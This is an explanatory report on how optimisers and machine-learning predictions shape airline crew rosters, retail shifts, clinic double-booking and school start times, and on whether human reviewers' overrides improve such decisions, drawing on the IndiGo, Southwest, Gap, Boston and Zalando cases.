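S falls while a person is awake and recovers during sleep, and C rises and falls with the body's daily rhythm. The model also allows for grogginess just after waking. According to *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, it is the core of a Boeing tool that advises airlines on how sleepy a roster will make their crews. An airline can add the model's score to its objective as a penalty, or reject any duty for which predicted alertness falls below a chosen level.

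Fatigue models are better at predicting how tired pilots feel than how well they perform. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of fatigue research, describes a test of a model called SAFE on 324 airline pilots. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the pilots' own ratings of their fatigue but only 0.57 with their reaction times, so the model accounted for about 72% of the variation in the ratings and 32% of the variation in reaction times. The pilots' ratings predicted reaction times better than the model did, with a correlation of 0.74, but a planner can't get those ratings a month in advance.

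SAFE also overestimated fatigue in the morning and underestimated it in the evening. A solver that minimised SAFE's fatigue score would therefore tend to favour evening duties, and pilots would be more tired than the plan predicted.

The fatigue models also describe an average person. *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* points out that people differ in how much sleep they need and how they respond to fatigue, so models built on group data can't predict an individual's fatigue. A good fatigue score is a reason to prefer one legal roster to another, but it is poor evidence that a particular pilot is fit to fly.

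### Why a legal limit is a poor target

As an invented example, suppose the law caps a duty, meaning a crew's working day, at 13 hours. An airline can cover the same flights with either two duties of 12 hours 50 minutes at a total cost of 100, or two duties of 11 hours at a total cost of 104. Both plans are legal, so a solver that minimises the planned cost chooses the longer duties.

A delay of just over ten minutes would then take a crew past the limit, and the airline would have to find a replacement. If each long duty has a 20% chance of overrunning and each overrun costs 30, the plan's average cost is

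100 + 2 × 0.2 × 30 = 112

The shorter duties cost 104 if they never overrun, and an average of 110 even if one in ten does. The longer duties are cheaper only if their chance of overrunning exceeds that of the shorter ones by less than about 7 percentage points.

A solver uses up spare time unless the objective gives that time a value. Planners can require a minimum buffer or add the expected cost of overruns to the objective. A model trained on past delays could estimate how likely each duty is to overrun. But the expected cost may still understate the danger, because a storm can delay many crews on the same day. The airline may then run out of reserve crews, and each further overrun could mean a cancelled flight.

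Tight schedules are also vulnerable to changes in the law. If the limit in the example fell to 12 hours, both longer duties would become illegal, but the shorter ones could stay as they were.

### IndiGo's thin margins

IndiGo, India's largest airline, couldn't assign enough crew when India introduced new duty rules that gave pilots more rest, the Deccan Herald reports. Between 3 and 5 December 2025, it cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. Naidu, the aviation minister, told parliament that IndiGo's daily flights fell to 706 on 5 December before recovering to more than 1,800.

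India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, appointed a four-member committee to investigate. The New Indian Express, in *DGCA slaps IndiGo with Rs 22 crore fine for massive flight disruptions*, lists the four causes the committee identified:

- over-optimisation of operations
- inadequate preparation for the new rules
- shortcomings in software support
- failures in management structure and operational control.

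The committee found that IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximise duty periods and left little margin for recovery. The airline had also increasingly relied on deadheading and swapping aircraft between flights.

A solver maximises duty periods only if its objective or settings reward that, and planners working by hand can also leave too little slack, so "over-optimisation" does not necessarily mean the software was at fault. The committee's list includes software problems but not machine learning, and most of the resulting action was against managers. According to Business Today's *IndiGo flight disruptions*, the regulator ordered IndiGo to relieve the senior vice president in charge of its operations control centre of operational duties, and warned or cautioned several others, including the chief executive.

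The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, including 204 million for failing to comply with the new rules for 68 days, at 3 million a day. It also demanded a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which it will release in stages as the airline makes reforms, including better rostering and fatigue management (Hindustan Times, *₹22cr fine, 50cr bank guarantee*). The Wire reports that the regulator also opened an inquiry into itself.

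The duty rules remain in dispute. By August 2026 IndiGo's chief executive had left, and its co-founder Rahul Bhatia had expressed concern that the rules could make Indian airlines less competitive, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026). A solver can calculate what an extra hour of rest costs an airline, but not whether the rest is worth that much.

### Southwest's lost crews

Southwest Airlines' breakdown in December 2022 began with a storm. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, his testimony to the US Senate, chief operating officer Andrew Watterson (2023) said that from 21 December, extreme cold and snow forced Southwest to cancel almost all its flights in Denver and then at Chicago Midway. A quarter of its flight crews were based at those two airports.

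Crews usually worked three-day pairings, so a crew that couldn't start on the first day also left later flights without a crew. As the storm moved east, communication between Southwest's control centres deteriorated. The airline began cancelling flights shortly before departure instead of in planned batches, and schedulers couldn't record the changes fast enough. The crew software kept running, but it couldn't reassign crews without a record of their current assignments.

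On 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days so it could get crews and aircraft back into position. It returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

Casey Murray (2023), president of the Southwest pilots' union, testified at the same hearing and put more of the blame on management. Southwest used one program to rearrange aircraft and passengers and another to rearrange crews. The aircraft program took little account of where crews were, so the two could produce contradictory plans. Other airlines used the same crew program during the storm without trouble, which suggests the program alone didn't cause the breakdown.

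Murray says the union had warned since 2014 that Southwest's scheduling technology and processes were failing. According to the union, the airline cancelled 16,700 flights and flew 517 without passengers to reposition crews and aircraft. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers instead of flying the planes. The union estimates that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours, many waiting overnight for new assignments.

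It therefore objected to poor tools and long duties, and the testimony doesn't mention fatigue models. Murray wanted Southwest to modernise the software and involve frontline staff in planning for emergencies, and he did not ask for less automation.

Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said that the airline's technology was overwhelmed but didn't cause the event. Watterson had earlier told staff that Southwest had aircraft available but that its technology couldn't match crews to them. Both accounts can be true if the storm and the late cancellations started the problem and the software then couldn't help solve it. Neither Watterson nor Murray attributes any of it to machine learning.

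The government's action doesn't settle the matter either. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023) imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for late refunds, poor flight notifications and an overwhelmed call centre. The department closed its investigation into unrealistic scheduling without deciding whether Southwest was guilty of it. In December 2025, it waived the last $11 million Southwest owed the Treasury, in recognition of the airline's $112.4 million investment in its operations control centre, according to the department's notice *Southwest Airlines* (2025).

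### Software that recommends

In October 2026, the aviation software company Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) introduced its first AI agents for airlines. One helps crew members trade trips. A software fault in trip trading once let American Airlines pilots drop thousands of flights. A second agent helps planners build pairings and rosters. Planners set targets for cost, fatigue, reserve cover and spare time between flights, and the agent turns these into a plan, so they no longer have to adjust the solver's settings by trial and error. A third agent ranks options for recovering from a disruption and explains the ranking.

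AVweb reports that the agents only make recommendations and that people remain responsible for acting on them. The company is still looking for airlines to help develop the system before a wider release in early 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the advice works. Customers may also delegate more later, since Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) said in July that they could keep "as much or as little human control over key decisions" as their operations required.

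SunExpress, a Turkish-German holiday airline, already uses its own software to decide which aircraft flies which route. The software accounts for operating limits, fuel efficiency and maintenance costs, as Haße (2026) reports in *Sun Express setzt bei der Umlaufplanung auf KI*. The airline expects savings but hasn't published figures. Its head of IT says that machine learning and optimisation determine what should be done, and the airline wants AI agents to carry out such decisions.

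### Planning ahead and recovering

A monthly plan is relatively easy to delegate because the airline can check it before anyone flies. A program can test each schedule against every rule, and planners can compare the cost with previous months and correct mistakes. If a learned method fails, there may be time to run the conventional solver, even if it takes two days. Past schedules also give the method plenty of routine examples to learn from.

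During a disruption, the airline may have only minutes to decide, and its information may already be wrong. A crew can run out of legal duty time while the program is still looking for an aircraft. Moving that crew may strand another flight or take seats from passengers. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) says that recovering aircraft and crews together is much more complex than recovering aircraft alone. It describes early attempts to use machine learning to shrink the problem or guide the search for a solution.

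Severe disruptions are also rare and differ from one another, so a learned model's training data may not include similar conditions. A fallback is harder to provide, too. When Southwest's schedulers resorted to pencil and paper, they couldn't keep up with the cancellations.

That failure is also the best argument for more automation in recovery, because people alone were too slow. A program that ranks every option in seconds could help a great deal, and a legality check could reject any option that broke a duty limit. But both would need data on where the crews were and how long they had been working. At Southwest, some crews spent hours on hold trying to give schedulers that information. Afterwards, the airline improved the tools that let crews report electronically and arranged for extra staff to help at the first sign of a backlog.

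Even with accurate records, the program lacks some information that matters on the day. A pilot who has slept badly may be unfit for a duty that satisfies every limit and has a good fatigue score. Murray calls pilots the final authority on safety, so a pilot can still refuse a legal assignment. The airline then needs another crew, which is easier to find if the original plan left some in reserve.

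## What do optimised schedules do to shift workers, patients and families?

Shop workers, patients and parents usually have less say over their schedules than pilots, who can refuse a duty even when it is legal. An optimiser can reach the best score while these people lose pay, time or sleep, because the score includes only what somebody wrote into the objective. Machine learning is often not the cause, since shops and schools have had this problem with ordinary forecasts and conventional optimisation. In clinics, learned predictions do affect who waits, but changing the objective has worked better than removing the predictions.

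### How a forecast becomes a shift

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a retail chain usually builds its schedules. Head office takes a store's sales or customer numbers from the same week last year and adjusts them for business trends and the weather. A formula turns this forecast into hours of work. The software gives those hours to full-time staff first and spreads the rest among part-timers, who have usually offered many more hours than the store needs.

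Suppose a shop is forecast to need two people all day, but five from noon to 2 p.m. and from 5 to 7 p.m. If the three extra people work from noon to 7 p.m., the shop pays each of them for three quiet hours. Splitting their shifts fits the forecast exactly and saves nine hours' wages, but each of them then gives up seven hours of the day for four hours' pay. The labour budget shows the saving but not the three unpaid hours in each worker's day.

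Setting schedules late also saves employers money. A forecast for Saturday is more accurate on Thursday than it was two weeks earlier, so a shop that waits pays for fewer unnecessary hours. With on-call shifts, a shop can cancel a shift a few hours before it starts. If rain keeps customers away, the shop saves the wages, but the employee may already have paid for child care or turned down other work.

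Employers have a serious argument for this flexibility, because labour makes up an estimated 85% of the costs a store can control, and earlier research found that matching staff to customer numbers is a key driver of profit. At the clothing chain Gap, however, Williams and colleagues found that customer numbers explained only 30% of the weekly variation in payroll hours, although most retailers assume that changing demand makes unstable schedules unavoidable. Store managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed deliveries and promotions after managers had published their schedules. Head office also announced visits by senior executives, and one manager used 70 hours of staff time to prepare for a visit that never happened.

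Understaffing can also distort later forecasts. If a customer leaves because nobody was free to find the right size, the lost sale doesn't appear in the records. Next year's forecast starts from the lower sales figure, so the store may be short of staff again.

### The Gap experiment

Between November 2015 and August 2016, Williams and colleagues tested steadier schedules in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago. They randomly assigned 25 stores to change their scheduling or carry on as before. Three stores from an earlier pilot joined the group that changed, bringing it to 19 stores and leaving 9 for comparison.

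Managers in the 19 stores tried to use standard start and end times and to give each person similar shifts every week. They also aimed to give a core group of staff at least 20 hours a week. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager, and thirteen of the stores received extra staff hours. Gap's scheduling software kept producing schedules as before, but managers usually overrode part or all of them.

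*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the published analysis of the experiment, estimates that in stores assigned steadier schedules, sales rose by 3.3% and hours of labour fell by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%. It compares stores by their assigned group, even where managers carried out few of the changes, so its sales estimate is more reliable than the 7% rise in median sales that Williams and colleagues reported earlier.

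One reason may be that fewer experienced employees left. Managers also found it easier to put people with the right skills on each shift, and some spent less time on scheduling. In one medium-sized store, the time needed to write the schedule fell from three or four hours to an hour and a half.

The schedules became only slightly steadier. For an employee with average experience, the variation in weekly hours fell by 4%. Most part-timers didn't get more work, and overall staff turnover stayed the same. Gap helped to fund the study. The stores' managers had volunteered, so a chain with less willing managers might get smaller benefits.

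The objective of Gap's scheduling software was a poor measure even of the company's own interests. The software treated employees as interchangeable and kept to a budget of hours, but it left out what unstable shifts cost Gap in turnover, training and poor service. Nothing in this case depended on machine learning, and a more accurate sales forecast would not have brought those costs into the objective.

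### Health and notice laws

Schedules can harm workers more than a labour budget shows. *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett, 2019) used Shift Project survey data from 27,792 US service workers at large retail and food-service chains. It found that unstable schedules were more strongly related to health and wellbeing than hourly wages were.

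According to the Russell Sage Foundation, 64% of workers who had had a shift cancelled reported psychological distress, compared with less than half of other workers. Poor sleep affected 82% of those who had had a shift cancelled and 72% of the others, and unhappiness affected 43% and 26%. About two-thirds of workers in one analysis of the survey got their schedules less than two weeks ahead, according to the UCSF School of Nursing. Parents were more likely to leave children alone or with a young sibling when schedules changed at the last minute.

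A survey can't prove that the schedules caused the distress, because chains that cancel shifts may also have harsher managers or heavier workloads. But a causal link is supported by an experiment at Gap, in which steadier schedules also improved workers' sleep and reduced their stress.

Fair-workweek laws make employers bear some of these costs. San Francisco's rules for retail chains, in force since October 2015, require employers to:

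- publish schedules two weeks ahead
- pay extra when they change a schedule after that
- give employees a good-faith estimate of their schedule
- offer additional hours to current part-timers before hiring anyone new.

By 2018, Seattle, New York City, Emeryville in California and the states of Oregon and New York had also passed scheduling laws. Such laws typically set a minimum notice period and require compensation for late changes.

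For an optimiser, the notice period is a hard constraint and the compensation is a penalty. If cancelling a shift saves $60 in wages and the law requires $30 in compensation, the shop gains $30 by cancelling. The employee gets $30 but loses the shift. If the compensation were $70, the shop would save $10 by keeping the shift.

The Gap experiment doesn't show what these laws achieve. Gap had already introduced two weeks' notice and ended on-call shifts in all its US stores, so both groups in the experiment had those protections. Gap's experience suggests employers can comply. Apart from three stores that kept losing managers, stores published 90% of their schedules on time. But Gap cut the notice period to ten days when the study ended, and managers said late changes from head office had continued throughout.

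### Who shares an appointment slot?

Clinics face uncertain demand too, because many patients miss their appointments. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) reports an average no-show rate of about 23% across four decades of studies worldwide. Clinics often respond by booking two people into the same slot. A learned model predicts how likely each patient is to attend, and an optimiser uses the predictions to decide which patients share a slot.

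Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic has four patients and three 20-minute slots. Two of the patients each attend with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.6. If both people in a shared slot turn up, one of them has to wait 20 minutes. The chance of this depends on the pair:

- 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the two patients most likely to attend
- 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for one patient of each kind
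- 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the two patients least likely to attend.

The optimiser picks the last pair, which also leaves the doctor with the least idle time. It gives them the final slot so that they can't delay anyone else. When one of these two patients turns up, there is a 60% chance that the other does too, and each is equally likely to be seen second. A patient in this pair who turns up therefore waits an average of 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6 minutes, while the other two patients never wait. Only people who keep their appointments have to wait, and they may include someone who has never missed one but resembles patients who have.

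Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. The usual scheduling method minimises a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. On the clinic's data, it made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients, although the objective did not include race.

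Samorani and colleagues then changed one part of the objective so that the program minimised the waiting time of the racial group predicted to wait longest, rather than everyone's waiting time. The table compares this change with other remedies. Schedule quality combines waiting time, idle time and overtime.

| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Usual objective and predictions | About 30% | None |
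| Same attendance probability for everyone | None | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the longest individual waits | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the worst-off racial group | Not significant | 1% |

Removing socio-economic data such as postcode and employment from the predictions didn't close the gap, because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlates with race. Dropping individual predictions closed it, but the clinic lost the benefit of knowing who was likely to come. The gap wouldn't have arisen without the learned predictions, but changing the scheduler's objective was the remedy that lost the least efficiency. That change requires the clinic to use patients' race in scheduling, which some clinics may be unwilling to do.

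*Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Amalina and An, 2026) describes a newer system with ten policies, trained in a simulation to decide whether to give each patient a single slot, double-book them or reject their request. The objectives rewarded effective use of slots, few occasions when both patients in a double-booked slot turned up, and an expected attendance close to one patient per slot. They did not include waiting time. Nine of the policies scored between 0.76 and 0.79 for effective use of slots, while fixed rules that double-booked anyone above a chosen no-show risk scored at most 0.71.

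The simulation ends when patients arrive, so it doesn't measure how long anyone waits or which patients wait most. A high predicted risk of absence was the strongest reason for double-booking, as in the example above. When the predictions overstated that risk by 5%, the policies double-booked too often and more patients arrived at the same time.

Predictions in real clinics can be much less accurate than that. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested a model from Epic, a health-records company, on 92,457 patients in north Texas. More than 142 healthcare organisations use the model. It rated a random patient who missed an appointment as higher risk than a random patient who didn't only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would achieve.

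The model also predicted about 14% fewer missed appointments among Black patients than there were. Because of this error, a clinic that double-books high-risk patients would put fewer Black patients in shared slots than it would with accurate predictions. But if the clinic offers high-risk patients help instead, some Black patients who need the help won't get it.

Models that predict missed appointments may be better used to help patients attend than to overbook. In a randomised study that Flagel describes, staff at a US health system for low-income patients phoned people whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15%. Missed appointments fell from 36% to 33% overall and from 42% to 36% among Black patients, which narrowed the racial gap. Flagel also cites a review that found only very weak evidence for overbooking based on predictions, and one academic health system rejected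 the practice as unfair.

Phone calls take staff time, though, and nobody has directly compared reminding only high-risk patients with reminding everyone, so it is unclear how much the prediction adds.

### Boston's school start times

A school timetable affects far more people at once than a clinic's schedule, and families can't easily avoid it. In December 2017, Boston Public Schools announced new start times that a computer program had chosen. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that one school in Dorchester would start at 7:15 instead of 8:30. CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests* reported that some elementary schools would start about two hours earlier.

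The district wanted high schools to start later, because research shows that teenagers do better with more sleep. It also wanted to control its bus costs, which depend on start times. As an invented example, suppose three schools need 20 buses each and a bus needs an hour between runs. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs 60 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same 20 buses can serve all three. A district that moves one school to a popular time must move another school away from it or pay for more buses.

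As designed, the plan achieved much of what the district wanted. GBH (2017) reported that high schools would start between 8:00 and 8:30, the time most parents preferred. The plan also removed a racial difference in early starts. Under the old times, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the new times, just under half of each group would start before 8:00.

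The schedule would therefore have distributed early starts more equally by making them more common for everyone, including the Black and Latino pupils who already had more of them. School officials acknowledged that there was little research on how such early starts affect young children's education.

More than 80 people signed up to complain at a city school committee meeting. One parent objected to young children waiting at bus stops at 6:30 in the morning. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, said she couldn't afford after-school care and asked who would pay for it. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups warned that the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour, according to Metro.

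That warning could be right even though the percentages are equal. A 7:15 start does less harm to parents who can work flexible hours or pay for child care. If fewer Black families have those options, the same share of early starts will do them more harm.

Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December, about two weeks after announcing the new times. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he said the plan would have met the district's academic goals but disrupted families more than the district had intended. The letter listed the policy's aims, which did not include keeping start times close to the existing ones. The dispute was about the objective, since nobody blamed a bad forecast or a failure of the optimisation.

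Three MIT researchers, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, created the schedule. Bertsimas later told an interviewer that it is hard for parents "to see the big picture" when a change harms their own children, according to K-12 Dive. But the big picture also included child care and family routines, which parents knew more about than the district did. The researchers continued working to make the district's transport more efficient, which doesn't require changing when schools start.

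### What fairness rules cost

A notice period gives workers time to plan, but it makes employers schedule from older forecasts, so a shop may pay for idle staff on a quiet day and have too few on a busy one. Two weeks' notice also doesn't help workers pay the rent if they are given only six hours that week. About half of Gap's part-timers wanted more hours.

A district could also limit how far any start time may move. In the bus example, suppose all three schools now start at 8:30 and none may move by more than 30 minutes. The best the district can do is 8:00, 8:30 and 9:00. The first and last schools can share buses, so the district needs 40 buses, compared with 20 without the limit. In Boston, a strict limit would have spared families the two-hour changes, but it would have preserved much of the racial difference in early starts.

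Another rule is to minimise the burden on the worst-off group. Under the old Boston times, the highest share of early starts in any racial group was 31%, and the new plan would have raised it to almost half. The old times were better by this rule, even though the new ones would have been more equal. But the answer changes if the groups are teenagers and young children, because teenagers were the ones losing sleep under the old times. Someone has to choose the groups and decide what counts as a burden before a solver can apply the rule, much as a ride-hailing firm has to choose which measure of drivers' incomes to equalise.

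A clinic could draw lots for the shared slot. In the earlier example, patients who turn up would then wait an average of 3.5 minutes if they belong to the group more likely to attend and 4 minutes if they don't. This is much fairer than waits of zero and 6 minutes, but the chance that someone has to wait rises from 36% to about 56%. The race-aware objective reduced efficiency far less at Samorani's clinic, probably because a full clinic session has many possible schedules that are almost equally good.

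*Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) proposes a limit on each person's worst-case wait, which doesn't require the clinic to classify patients by race. The limit can also reflect how long people say they are willing to wait. If the clinic in the example promised that nobody would wait more than ten minutes, it couldn't double-book a 20-minute slot. It would see at most three patients instead of four, and the fourth might wait days for another appointment. The guarantee doesn't cover that delay because it applies only to people who already have a slot.

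These rules do not specify who chooses them. Williams and colleagues interviewed store managers before designing their changes, then tried the changes in three stores first. This took months but produced practices that managers could use. Boston surveyed parents about start times, but one mother told the school committee that it had asked parents what they wanted and then gone ahead with its own plan. Asking people without letting their answers change the objective can make them angrier.

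People who take part in a decision can still have conflicting interests, and those who turn up may not represent everyone. The parents at Boston's meeting were mostly white, while Black and Latino pupils had more of the early starts under the old times. The teachers' union, quoted in the Dorchester Reporter, welcomed the withdrawal but said it would be difficult news for families who had wanted later high-school starts and for schools where lessons begin at 9:30 a.m. and end after 4:10 p.m.

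## Do people improve an optimiser's decisions by reviewing them?

People can improve an optimiser's decisions if they have information it lacks and time to act on it. When companies tested this, overrides raised profits on some products and lowered them on others. Reviewers can also accept bad recommendations, which is harder to study because it leaves no override on record.

An airline's planners have days to check a monthly roster, but nobody can check ride-hailing matches that a program makes every few seconds. Even when decisions are made less often, there can be too many to review. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, revises its discounts every week, and its average product category contains about 39,000 products. A manager who spent 30 seconds on each product would need 325 hours a week to review one average category.

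### Approvals, exceptions and rules

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, step in only for exceptions, or set the rules and check the overall results. Zalando sets rules and lets people step in for exceptions, according to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). An algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country, within limits such as a maximum weekly price change. Category managers, who follow one part of the fashion market closely, can replace that discount with a larger one. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices.

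A second group of managers then approves the overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall discount level suits each country's targets. Nobody at this stage judges individual prices, although the process looks like approval of every change.

### What overrides did to profits

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a US car-parts chain. A machine-learning tool flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores, and the chain's merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned stores to follow or ignore the merchants' overrides for 12 months. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

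Following the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The tool had little sales history for these products, while merchants could ask suppliers what car dealers were buying. The overall result was negative because most of the chain's products were older.

A later trial at a spare-parts chain had a better result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let 24 merchants adjust the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. The adjustments raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. Merchants may do better when they correct a forecast and let the algorithm make the decision, but the two trials also involved different decisions, so comparing them can't confirm this.

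An adjustment has to contain enough information to outweigh the noise it adds. If the algorithm's forecast error is ε and the merchant changes the forecast by η, the variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The variance falls only if the covariance is below −½ var(η).

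In an invented example, one forecast is 10 units too high and another is 10 too low. If a merchant knows this and moves each forecast 6 units in the right direction, the average squared error falls from 100 to 16. If the merchant instead picks each direction at random, the errors become 4 or 16, and the average squared error rises to 136. In the trial, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, but their information removed 4,130, so the forecasts improved.

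The improvement was greatest for new products, where the average squared error fell by about 60%. The error barely changed for established products, but profits on the high-margin ones rose. Forecasts for those products seemed to get better and forecasts for low-margin products worse, shifting errors to products where they cost less.

Zalando's two experiments also found good and bad overrides. The first blocked overrides on about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only overrides that ranked in the bottom half on a forecast of their effect on profit margins. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because the products had been earning very little. Managers sometimes discount products to clear excess stock, and a 15-day test leaves out the later cost of unsold stock.

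The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides in the test group for 13 days. Revenue from the affected products fell by 38%, with no statistically significant change in profit. Blocking the half of the overrides that had better forecasts reduced profit. Zalando could therefore predict which overrides were worth keeping before applying them.

### Information, mistakes and self-interest

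Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where a program tells packers which box to use and how to arrange the items. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, some because they had found a better solution and others because they couldn't or didn't want to follow complicated instructions.

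The program was designed to fill boxes as fully as possible and did not account for how hard a tight arrangement is to pack. Packers revealed this omission by switching to larger boxes. Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages would be switched, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, this cut the switching rate for the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and their average packing time by 4.5%.

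Store managers can also misread their own sales figures, which leave out customers who wanted a product after it had sold out. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* finds that managers cut automated orders because of this mistake, and that blocking the cuts suspected of stemming from it would reduce shortages at a reasonable inventory cost. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that managers also delayed recommended orders and placed orders when the system recommended none.

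*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a large retailer where overrides helped when historical data was limited or conditions were uncertain. They did harm when managers faced pressure from others or had incentives that conflicted with the company's aims. Managers seemed to have some sense of when to step in. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that, at a company that stocks parts, managers' changes improved stocking decisions for parts with volatile demand, and the odds of an override were 5.71% higher for those parts.

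Staffing decisions also affect workers' interests. According to Harvard Business School, Kwon, Raman and Tamayo analysed five years of records from a grocery chain with more than 500 stores, where managers could override an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) describes the work as a study of how such overrides can raise productivity, and argues that inconsistent schedules may match staff to demand but increase lateness and absence. A manager who keeps someone's shifts steady may therefore be correcting for lateness and absence that the forecast doesn't include.

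Amazon is testing software that decides how many people each part of a warehouse needs and recommends moving workers between areas. Managers and the company disagree about how to interpret overrides of its recommendations. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports managers' complaints that the software removed staff after brief dips in package numbers, even when the work would return within minutes. One manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, a large man, was much better at chasing packages than Henrietta, a small woman of 67. A manager may know such things from watching people work, but may also be guessing from their age and size.

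A less flattering explanation is that some warehouses kept more staff than they needed and edited time records to hide the extra hours, according to internal Amazon documents reported in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (IT之家, 2026). One planning document set enforcement of the software's decisions as the goal for 2026, and another argued that Amazon couldn't measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. Amazon says that the tests involve only a few US sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions and that the reported problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

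To measure the algorithm without enforcing every recommendation, Amazon could follow the managers' overrides on some randomly chosen shifts and ignore them on others, as the car-parts chain did with its stores. Unlike full enforcement, this would also show how much the overrides help or hurt.

### Accepting bad advice

In the car-parts trial, if merchants had accepted every recommendation to remove a new product, the chain would have lost the 23% gain that their objections produced. Merchants can learn from accepting bad advice because they eventually see the profit figures. But in a control room, a dangerous recommendation may cause no harm for years because the failure it would have made worse does not happen in that time.

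Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links them to the company's AI projects, including inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Advice can sound current and specific even when its source is out of date, so a reviewer needs to see where it came from.

Demand planners make fewer changes as a forecasting algorithm improves, according to Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*. This is reasonable, since there are fewer errors to correct, but planners who have stopped looking closely may be slow to notice when conditions change and the algorithm gets worse. Planners also react more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than from traditional models, partly because they expect more from AI. One conspicuous error could therefore make them reject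 good forecasts.

Most of the field trials took place in shops and warehouses, where a bad decision usually costs money and the company can try again. These trials provide weaker evidence about grid operators, who train for emergencies but may have only minutes to judge a recommendation.

### Losing practice

A reviewer may also have to take over when the software fails, which requires skills that reviewing doesn't exercise. Suppose a dispatcher who used to make 20 plans a month by hand now makes one a year. That plan will probably be harder than most of the old ones, because software tends to fail in unusual conditions. CIGRE's working group has the same worry about grid operators whose role in decisions shrinks.

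The evidence on skill loss in scheduling and dispatch is thin. Zalando's experiments lasted about two weeks, and even a year-long trial could miss a decline that takes several years. Southwest's schedulers couldn't keep up when they fell back on pencil and paper in 2022, but the number of cancellations could have overwhelmed well-practised schedulers too.

Companies may lose information as well as skill. The car-parts merchants knew about new products because they talked to suppliers. If they no longer decided what to stock, they would have less reason to ask suppliers about new ones, and the company might not notice the loss until the next new product sold badly. George Mason University suggests dividing the work so that merchants choose the products and the algorithm allocates them to stores. The merchants would still use their contacts but wouldn't have to review every combination of product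 and store.

### The case against a nominal reviewer

Some laws and policies require a person to oversee automated decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 40 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. Requiring a reviewer can then make a faulty system seem acceptable and let the agency that chose it and the company that sold it avoid responsibility.

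Lack of time is part of the problem. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, Hindi (2025) reports Green as saying that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Someone who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift, for example, has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can check 48 and have to approve the other 352 unchecked. Any of those that goes wrong will still have a person's approval on record.

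One argument for human review is that people can do it well if they have enough time, relevant information, the authority to reject decisions and regular practice. The retail trials support part of this. Merchants added the most value where they had information that the algorithm lacked, and the companies normally let them act on it. But the same merchants, with the same authority, made worse decisions about older products. Good working conditions therefore don't guarantee good reviews, so someone has to measure whether a particular kind of review helps.

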